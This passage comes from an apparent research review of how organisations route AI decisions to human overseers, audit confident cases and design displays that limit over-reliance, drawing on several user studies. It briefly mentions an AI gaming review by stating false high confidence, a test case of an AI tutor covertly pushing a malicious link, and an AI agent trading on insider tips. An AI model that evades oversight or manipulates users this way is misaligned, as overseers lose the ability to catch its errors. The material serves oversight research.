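### Why better calibration did not help

Shi and colleagues rescaled the models' confidence to match their accuracy more closely, but this didn't make routing reliable. Rescaling barely changes how the answers are ranked, so an AUROC of around 0.7 stays around 0.7. If the threshold is rescaled too, people receive almost the same cases as before.

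Calibration can matter when a rule compares the AI's confidence with a person's, because rescaling one can change which is higher. It also matters when an organisation uses one threshold for several kinds of task, but the usual method of rescaling can hide the problem in that case. The fact-checker's AI in the earlier example looked perfectly calibrated overall, but when it gave a verdict on a date with 95% confidence, it was right only 70% of the time. A 90% threshold would let all of those verdicts through without review, although people who are right 80% of the time would do better.

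In the safety suite, the average gap between confidence and accuracy after rescaling was only 4 to 9 points with all the datasets pooled, but still 14 to 18 points within individual datasets. An organisation that routes only one kind of case will face the larger gap.

Separate thresholds for each kind of task would help with this, but they require enough cases of each kind with known answers. They also aren't sufficient, since Xu and colleagues fitted thresholds to each group of datasets and gained only 0.4 points.

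### Letting the AI decide confident cases

Agarwal and colleagues found the best threshold in a different way. They measured how often people classified a statement correctly after seeing each AI estimate, and compared this with how often the AI would be right on its own. People added a lot when the AI gave a statement a 50% chance of being true, classifying 62% of those statements correctly. They did worse than the AI when its estimate was below 33% or above 69%.

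The resulting policy lets the AI decide the confident cases alone and sends people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's estimate. The researchers tested it on the new participants in their second stage, so they measured the result on different data from the data they used to choose the cut-offs.

| Policy | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide everything, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People decide everything, with the estimate | 72.3% |
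| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without the estimate | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with the estimate | 74.9% |

The last two policies are statistically indistinguishable, so nearly all of the benefit came from dividing up the work rather than from showing people the estimate. The best policy also reduced the average human time per statement from 45 seconds to 20, counting zero seconds for statements the AI decided.

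This is good evidence for routing when the aim is overall accuracy, all mistakes are equally bad and the AI is calibrated. In oversight, the last two conditions often don't hold. Even a calibrated AI makes some confident errors, and under routing people catch none of them because nobody checks the confident cases.

The AI may also stop being calibrated. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a designer can recalibrate an AI using cases with known answers. But once the AI alone decides the cases it is confident about, people no longer routinely judge them. If it starts making more errors on those cases, perhaps because it is getting a new kind of question, the people reviewing uncertain cases may see no change.

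As models improve, accuracy alone becomes a weaker reason to send cases to people. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o, the model in their experiment, with GPT-5.6 Sol. The best policy would send people far fewer cases than before, though still a substantial share, and would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide every case. This assumes that people would respond to the new model's estimates as they did to GPT-4o's. If the result is right, the main reason to keep people involved in a task like this is to catch errors that have little effect on accuracy figures, many of which the AI makes with high confidence.

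### Auditing confident cases at random

One reply is to keep the threshold but also have people review a random sample of the cases above it. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) treats this as a mathematical problem. An AI makes a series of decisions, each with a confidence score, and a policy chooses which ones to audit. The auditor learns whether a decision was wrong only by auditing it. The aim is to audit as few decisions as possible while limiting

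escape rate = expected errors that nobody audits / expected errors in total.

If audits always find and correct errors, this is 1 minus the catch rate. With the threshold that Jain and colleagues used, it was 125/236, or 53%.

Random audits are a low-effort way to discover that confident errors exist. If a share *e* of confident answers is wrong, the chance of finding at least one error in *n* audits is 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) uses this kind of calculation to plan audits of research done by AI, and gives the figure in the first row below. The other rows use the same formula.

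| Share of confident answers that are wrong | Audits needed for a 99% chance of finding an error |
|---|---|
| 25% | 17 |
| 7.6% (as in the fact-checking study) | 59 |
| 1% | 459 |
| 0.1% | 4,603 |

These numbers hold only if auditors recognise every error in the cases they check. If they recognise only half, the figure in the second row rises from 59 to 119. Auditors therefore need more time or better sources than ordinary reviewers. Mixing the sampled cases in with the uncertain ones, without labels, would probably also help, because reviewers may look less hard at a case if they know the AI was confident about it. In the fact-checking study, only 8% of the AI's confident answers were wrong, compared with 40% of its low-confidence ones.

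Measuring the error rate takes more audits than finding one error. Reviewers who audited 5% of the 1,638 confident sentences would check 82 and find about six errors. The 95% confidence interval for the true error rate would then run from roughly 3% to 15%. That interval would rule out 99% accuracy but is too wide to reveal a modest decline in accuracy.

Audits on this scale catch very few errors themselves, and in the same example 119 of the 125 confident errors would still go through. People would have to review about 1,330 of the 1,638 sentences to reduce the escape rate from 53% to 10% by random audits alone, which is most of the work that routing was meant to save. Raising the threshold would be more efficient, because the AI made more errors at moderate confidence than at very high confidence. The audits are useful mainly for showing when to raise it.

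A random sample has an advantage over any confidence threshold because the AI's stated confidence can't affect which cases people review. Jain and colleagues warn that future AI systems might deliberately sabotage the rating process. Under a threshold, such a system could avoid review by stating high confidence. *Selective Auditing* also allows for this possibility, since its model lets errors and confidence scores be adversarial and adapt to earlier audits.

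But a sample can't protect against a single disastrous error, because it probably won't include that case. *Comprehension Audits* recommends choosing some audits at random and others by importance or novelty, and the same reasoning applies to routing. In the earlier example, a 10-minute check was worthwhile only when the AI's confidence was below 87.5%. If a missed error wastes 100 hours instead of 100 minutes, the same check is worthwhile whenever confidence is below 99.8%. Almost no AI's confidence is reliable enough to distinguish 99.8% from 98%, so people should review every case with stakes this high, however confident the AI is.

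## What should overseers see so that they still judge for themselves?

Once a case reaches a person, the organisation has to decide whether to show them the AI's verdict, confidence, reasoning and sources. An overseer who sees all of these has the most information but the least need to form their own opinion, and without one they are unlikely to notice that the AI is wrong.

### Nine displays of the same AI

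Jain and colleagues compared these choices in their fact-checking task. Their assistant split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, quoted the pages it found, explained what the quotes meant for each claim and gave a verdict. Because the output always had the same parts, the researchers could hide some and leave the rest unchanged. They divided online raters into ten groups, averaging 72 people each. One group worked without AI, and the other nine each saw a different display.

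The table covers the 280 sentences that routing would send to people because the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower. "No clear change" means no statistically significant difference from the raters who worked without AI.

| What raters saw | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
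| Search results and selected quotes | 79.3% | 64.0%, no clear change |
| The same with reasoning but no verdict (one version with confidence, one without) | Higher | No clear change |
| Verdict | Higher | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Higher | About 53% |
| Quotes, reasoning and verdict | 86% | About 45% |
| Quotes, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | About 46% |
| Two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

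The three approximate figures are conversions from the published regression results and averages, so they could be off by a few points.

Accuracy on the AI's errors fell when the display showed a verdict with its confidence (p = .042), while a verdict alone had no significant effect. This doesn't show that adding the confidence caused the harm, because the estimated harm from the verdict alone may have been almost as large and just missed significance. With nine displays compared to the same group, a p-value of .042 could also easily arise by chance. The evidence of harm is much stronger for the two displays that combined reasoning with a verdict (p < .001 for each).

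The AI was unsure about all these sentences. Displays with confidence would have labelled it "low", with a figure of 62% or less, which was accurate because the AI was right on 60.5% of the sentences. Raters without AI were right on 67.3%, so raters with AI had no good reason to defer to it, but many apparently did. An accurate label of low confidence therefore did not prevent over-reliance, and adding confidence to the full explanation made little difference in either direction.

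When the AI was right, showing the full explanation without confidence helped about as much as it hurt when the AI was wrong. Overall accuracy rose from 67.3% to 69.8%, but the change was not significant. On these sentences, that display does net harm if missing an AI error is more than about 1.4 times as bad as rejecting a correct verdict.

### Evidence without a verdict

Evidence-only assistance shows the overseer the sources the AI found, without its verdict, reasoning or confidence. It was the only display that improved raters' accuracy where the AI was right without reducing it where the AI was wrong. Raters who saw the search results and selected quotes were right 73.3% of the time overall, six percentage points more often than raters without AI (p = .023).

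Showing the evidence without the verdict may work because the AI can find the right page and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Suppose the assistant quotes a page that gives the correct opening year for a bridge, but confuses it with the year construction began and rates a false sentence accurate. A fact-checker who sees only the quote may notice that the years don't match, while one who reads the verdict first may take the quote as support for it. This explanation is plausible but untested, because Jain and colleagues did not check how often the evidence was good when the verdict was wrong.

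The AI's selection of quotes also seems to matter. Raters who saw the search results without selected quotes did no better than raters without AI, although they spent longer on each sentence than any other group.

When the AI was right, people who saw only the evidence, without the AI's verdict, were about 7 points less accurate than people who saw the full explanation, but when it was wrong, they were about 19 points more accurate. If these differences held for an AI that is right 90% of the time, showing only the evidence would be better when missing an error is at least three times as bad as rejecting a correct verdict.

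Every display also slowed raters down, the quotes by a lot, perhaps because people opened the linked pages. The extra time may be part of why the display works, because people who do their own research seem to catch more errors, as in the medical study by Kim and colleagues.

The evidence for this display is promising but not strong. The display did significantly better than the verdict with confidence and the two opposing outputs, but not significantly better than the other displays. With nine displays to compare, a strict correction for chance would require a p-value below about .006. Neither its overall gain nor its gain where the AI was right (p = .009) meets that threshold.

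The benefit also disappeared with practice. In a later round, when the same pool of raters had become better at the task, people without AI were right on 74.1% of the low-confidence sentences. Showing evidence made no significant difference to accuracy, and the full display with confidence lowered it to 70.0% (p = .004). An organisation that tests a display on new staff could therefore keep using it after it has begun to lower their accuracy.

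The study's best result came from a round between these two, in which Jain and colleagues collected enough ratings with evidence to take a majority vote on each sentence. The vote was right on 84.5% of the low-confidence sentences, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of unaided raters in the first round. But people who had already done the task could join the round with evidence, so some of the 13-point difference probably comes from practice too.

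More importantly for oversight, these tests provide little evidence about whether people catch an AI's confident errors. At higher confidence, some of the fuller displays led to better overall accuracy than evidence alone, but we would also expect this if people simply copied an AI that is nearly always right.

### Hiding the confidence is not enough

If stated confidence makes people defer, an organisation could hide it and still show the AI's answers. Shi and colleagues tried this on their safety suite. Claude Sonnet 4.6 listed up to three answers to each item, with a short reason for each. Raters saw the answers in random order, without the model's ranking or confidence.

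They also tested a second kind of help, in which Gemini 3 Flash split each item into smaller questions. The model filled in the answers it was confident about, showed its confidence, and left the others for the rater. Raters could change any answer before giving a final judgment.

| Type of help | Catch rate without help | Catch rate with help | Change where the AI was right | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
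| Three candidate answers, confidence hidden | 36.7% | 20.6% | +7.3 points | 62.5% → 61.7% |
| Delegated subtasks, confidence shown | 36.2% | 21.8% | +11.5 points | 62.5% → 64.5% |

These figures are for the most common answer among three raters. The catch rate was about 40% lower with either kind of help, whether or not people could see the model's confidence. With the subtasks, the catch rate fell even though overall accuracy rose. As with the full explanation in the fact-checking study, the subtasks would do net harm if missing an error is more than about 1.4 times as bad as rejecting a right answer.

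The drop also appeared on tasks where a missed error would be dangerous. Raters working alone correctly refused 89.7% of a household robot's detailed plans for unsafe tasks. That rate fell to 81.2% with three candidates and 84.9% with subtasks, though raters became better at accepting safe plans.

The content of the candidate answers seems to have persuaded people. Two of the tasks, judging whether an AI's message was deceptive and choosing which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred, had only two possible answers. On items where Sonnet favoured the wrong answer but also listed the right one, raters who picked a listed answer chose the right one 11% of the time on the first task and 16% on the second. Choosing at random would have been right half the time. People couldn't see which answer the model favoured, but they mostly chose it, perhaps because it came with the more convincing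 reason or because they would have found it plausible on their own.

One of the deception items shows how this can happen. An AI trading agent bought shares after receiving insider tips, and its report to its manager mentioned the tips. The correct answer was that the report was not deceptive, and all three raters without help said so. All three who saw the candidates called it deceptive, but with less confidence (50%, 25% and 50%, compared with 75%, 75% and 50% for the raters without help). They seem to have given the AI's answer despite doubting it.

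The AI often filled in every subtask, leaving raters nothing to judge. On questions about different cultures, it filled in 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it filled in all of them. In one item, where raters had to choose between two chatbot replies, the subtasks all led to the wrong reply. The three raters with subtasks took between 57 and 347 seconds, and all chose the wrong reply. Those without subtasks took 27 to 80 seconds, and all chose the right one. Across the suite, spending much more time did not consistently improve accuracy.

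Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational. They collected the data for each type of help in separate studies, and we can't tell from their records whether they assigned people at random, so the groups may have differed in skill. They also counted the AI as wrong when its separate answer to an item was wrong, though the rater may have seen different advice. On some factual questions, the model could search the web when answering by itself but not when advising raters. The size of the drop is therefore uncertain, but the drop occurred with both kinds of help, and the fact-checking study found a similar pattern.

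### Two candidates

An earlier test by Xu and colleagues had a less worrying result. For the study's 122 low-confidence questions, they showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with an explanation. When the model's preferred answer was right, people's accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. When it was wrong, the change in accuracy, from 19.3% to 24.6%, was not significant.

The catch rate may not have fallen because it was already so low. People who get only 19% of such questions right alone have few right answers to lose, and the second candidate may sometimes have been right. But when the model was wrong, people still adopted its suggestion 61% of the time. They were right in 22% of those cases, compared with 29% when they rejected the suggestion. The choice between two answers therefore helped people use the AI's knowledge but did little to help them notice its mistakes.

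Xu and colleagues also tried delegated subtasks, which failed completely on transcripts where people had to judge whether an AI was acting suspiciously. In one transcript, an AI tutor was secretly trying to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini split the item into ten questions on topics like weeds and groundcover plants, and none was about what the tutor was doing. An AI that chooses which questions an overseer considers can leave out the one that matters, even if it states no confidence. In the later suite, Shi and colleagues had the model explain how each subtask related to the overall task, but the catch rate still fell.

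### Arguments for both answers

Showing the case for each side might stop people from settling on the first argument they read. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested this with 192 people. Each answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban (an invented language), which few of them knew anything about. They gave their own answer and a probability that it was right, then questioned a 2023 OpenAI model for as long as they liked and answered again. Before questioning the model, half of them read two arguments it had written, one for each answer.

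The model was right on three of the four questions each person saw. People were right 55% of the time before using it and 71% afterwards, slightly below the 75% they would have scored by always accepting its answer.

Recchia and colleagues found that people who had read both arguments were more accurate on the questions the model got wrong than people who hadn't (p < .001). They found no matching drop in accuracy on the questions it got right. Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without, which was not a significant difference. If the whole difference came from the quarter of questions the model got wrong, the arguments would have raised the catch rate by about 16 points.

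The arguments also made people more cautious about the model's answer. After the conversation, the odds they gave to its answer rose by an average factor of about 3 if they had read both arguments and 5 if they hadn't. However, those who had read both arguments gave slightly less accurate final probabilities overall. The model was usually right, so people who trusted it more were often more accurate.

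The researchers had not planned to test the effect on wrong answers separately, so this result needs to be replicated before an organisation relies on it. In the fact-checking study, two opposing outputs neither helped nor harmed raters. The outputs were twice as long as any other display, and Jain and colleagues suspect that many raters ignored them. The team also hadn't trained its model to argue for both sides. Recchia's participants had more time and could ask follow-up questions about the arguments.

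Those questions sometimes exposed the errors. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which people ended up right although the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of them, people had found contradictions in what the model wrote or combined several of its replies. In another 20, the model had given the right answer during the conversation. People would have neither kind of clue with a newer model that is consistently wrong.

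### Research after seeing the answer

Evidence helped raters who had not seen a verdict, but it may work differently for people who already know the AI's answer. In their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on similar subjects. For each question, participants made an estimate, read an answer and argument from GPT-4, and made a second estimate. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes before making a final estimate. The researchers told participants that the AI was right most of the time but not always.

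After researching a question, people were more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. This also happened in the second wave, when they earned an extra $15 for each right answer. Their final accuracy was about 74%, compared with 75% for GPT-4, so 20 minutes of research per question produced no improvement over accepting the AI's answer.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. An argument for a wrong answer can contain many true statements. Someone who checks them one by one will find support for most of them, and may become surer of the conclusion without testing the faulty step.

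Another explanation is that the easily available sources pointed towards the wrong answer, which could mislead both GPT-4 and a careful researcher who never saw its answer. To separate the two explanations, the experiment would need a large group who researched the same questions without the AI. It had only ten such people, who averaged 73%.

Those ten people's scores varied more than those of the other groups, with a standard deviation of 12 points compared with 4 to 6. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw the AI's answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the AI's answers seems to have pulled everyone's accuracy towards the AI's. This helps weak overseers but wastes the skill of strong ones, although ten people are too few to be sure.

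### Answering first

An organisation can also show overseers everything but make them commit to an answer first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this as one of several "cognitive forcing functions", designs that make people think before they can accept advice. The others made people wait for the advice or ask for it. As a group, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing people the AI's recommendation and an explanation. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so staff may look for ways around them.

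Later tests, such as Yan's experiment with student teachers, mostly support answering first, though not every study found a benefit. Answering first also doesn't fully protect people from bad advice. The puzzle-solvers in the study by Fregosi and colleagues all answered first, but still abandoned many right answers when a confident AI disagreed. Everyone in both of Recchia's experiments also gave a first estimate. In the first experiment, the odds people gave to the model's answer still rose by an average factor of 2.2 when that answer was wrong, compared with 4.5 when it was right.

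People who have committed to an answer may also reject more good advice. In the study by Küper and colleagues, dermatologists answered first and then rejected most of the AI's corrections. Yan found no such effect, but the participants were student teachers, who may be more willing than experienced doctors to change their minds.

The time needed to catch each extra error depends on how rare errors are. Suppose that answering first takes an extra minute per case and raises the catch rate by 16 percentage points, as in Yan's experiment. If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, overseers catch 1.6 more errors in every 100 cases and spend about an hour on each extra catch. If it is wrong in 1% of cases, each extra catch takes more than ten hours. That could be worthwhile for a hospital but not for a company that labels photographs.

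A simpler alternative is for the software to show the advice only after a delay. This slows every case, and people may not use the time to think. Requiring overseers to answer before they see the advice at least records what they believed beforehand, so an organisation can see how often they change their minds and whether they do so in the right cases.

### Warnings, checklists and bonuses

Warnings are the easiest measure to add, and the fact-checking study used them heavily. Jain and colleagues told raters in the tutorial that the assistant made mistakes and that they should be critical of it. They warned raters again above each display that the information could be misleading, and added the words "could be incorrect" to each verdict. People still over-relied on the fuller displays. Because everyone with AI assistance saw these warnings, the experiment can't show whether people would have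 done even worse without them.

A warning that changes behaviour can make people reject good advice along with bad. This happened when Li and colleagues told people that an AI was overconfident. Bo and colleagues tested a fixed reminder to verify, which looked better but helped on only one of two tasks.

More detailed guidance on what to check can slightly lower overseers' scores. In the second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, half of the freelancers also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer. In the first wave, people with the list scored 72%, compared with 74% for those without it (p = .027). The difference was not significant in the second wave, which had bonuses and revised instructions.

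Over both waves, the list of suggested questions made people less willing to move towards the AI's answer when it was right, as a warning would, but no less willing when it was wrong. Experts judged that only about 40% of the questions were likely to help a non-expert find the answer, and people who worked through the rest had less time for their own ideas.

Paying for accuracy also did little to reduce over-reliance. Jain and colleagues offered some raters double pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. Among raters working without AI, the bonus raised accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1% on the sentences the AI got wrong. But raters who were offered the same bonus and saw the AI's verdict with the full explanation were right on only about 40% of those sentences, by a rough conversion of the published result.

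### What each measure costs

| Measure | Effect on catching errors | Correct advice lost | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence only | No harm (61.5% → 64.0%), where fuller displays did harm | None compared with no AI, about 7 points compared with the full explanation | Much slower than working without AI |
| Hiding confidence but showing candidate answers | Catch rate still fell (36.7% → 20.6%) | None: accuracy rose by 7.3 points where the AI was right | Varied by task, with no consistent benefit |
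| Arguments for both answers | Helped in one exploratory analysis, no change in another study | No clear loss | Two arguments to read for each case |
| Answering first | Catch rate 37% → 54% in one study, mixed results elsewhere | No significant loss in that study | One extra answer for each case |
| Delayed advice | Reduced over-reliance when grouped with similar designs | Not known separately | The delay, on every case |
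| General warnings | Did not prevent over-reliance | Warned people rejected more right advice in one study | Almost none |
| AI-written checklist | No benefit | People used right answers less | Used up part of the research time |
| Bonus for accuracy | Helped people without AI, but did not prevent over-reliance | No clear loss | Slightly slower work |

Showing overseers only the evidence and requiring them to answer first have the best support, and an organisation could combine the two. The overseer would see the AI's sources, give an answer, and only then see the AI's verdict and confidence. If the overseer and the AI disagreed, the case could go to a second person who had seen neither answer. This would keep the overseer's first judgment independent of the AI's verdict while still making use of that verdict. None of these studies tested the combination, and it would take more time than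 either measure alone.

### When the answer is already on the screen

Hiding the verdict is easiest when one AI advises on another's work. A fact-checker can read a sentence from the first AI without seeing the second AI's verdict on it. A clinic can also hide its software's reading of a photograph until the dermatologist has given an opinion. But the AI's answer can't be hidden from someone whose job is to review a program or report the AI wrote.

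In that case, the organisation can still hold back the AI's assessment of its work, such as its stated confidence or its claim that all the tests passed. It can also ask the overseer to decide beforehand what a correct answer must include. In the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues, writing down in advance that refunds must reduce the total would have pointed people to a test that exposed the hidden bug.

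Overseers may also guess an answer that nobody shows them. Recchia and colleagues give the example of an evaluator who has to judge whether a powerful model is truthful when it claims to be aligned, meaning that its goals match what people intend. The evaluator knows what the model will claim and that it is usually right about other things, and may work for a company that hopes the claim is true. Hiding the claim would not remove any of these reasons to believe it.

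Evidence can steer people too, because the AI chooses what to quote. In the fact-checking study, software checked that every quote matched the search results word for word, so the AI couldn't invent one. But it could have picked three pages that repeat a mistake and left out the one that corrects it. An overseer who suspects this can look through the full search results or run a new search, but this uses up some of the time the AI's selection was meant to save.
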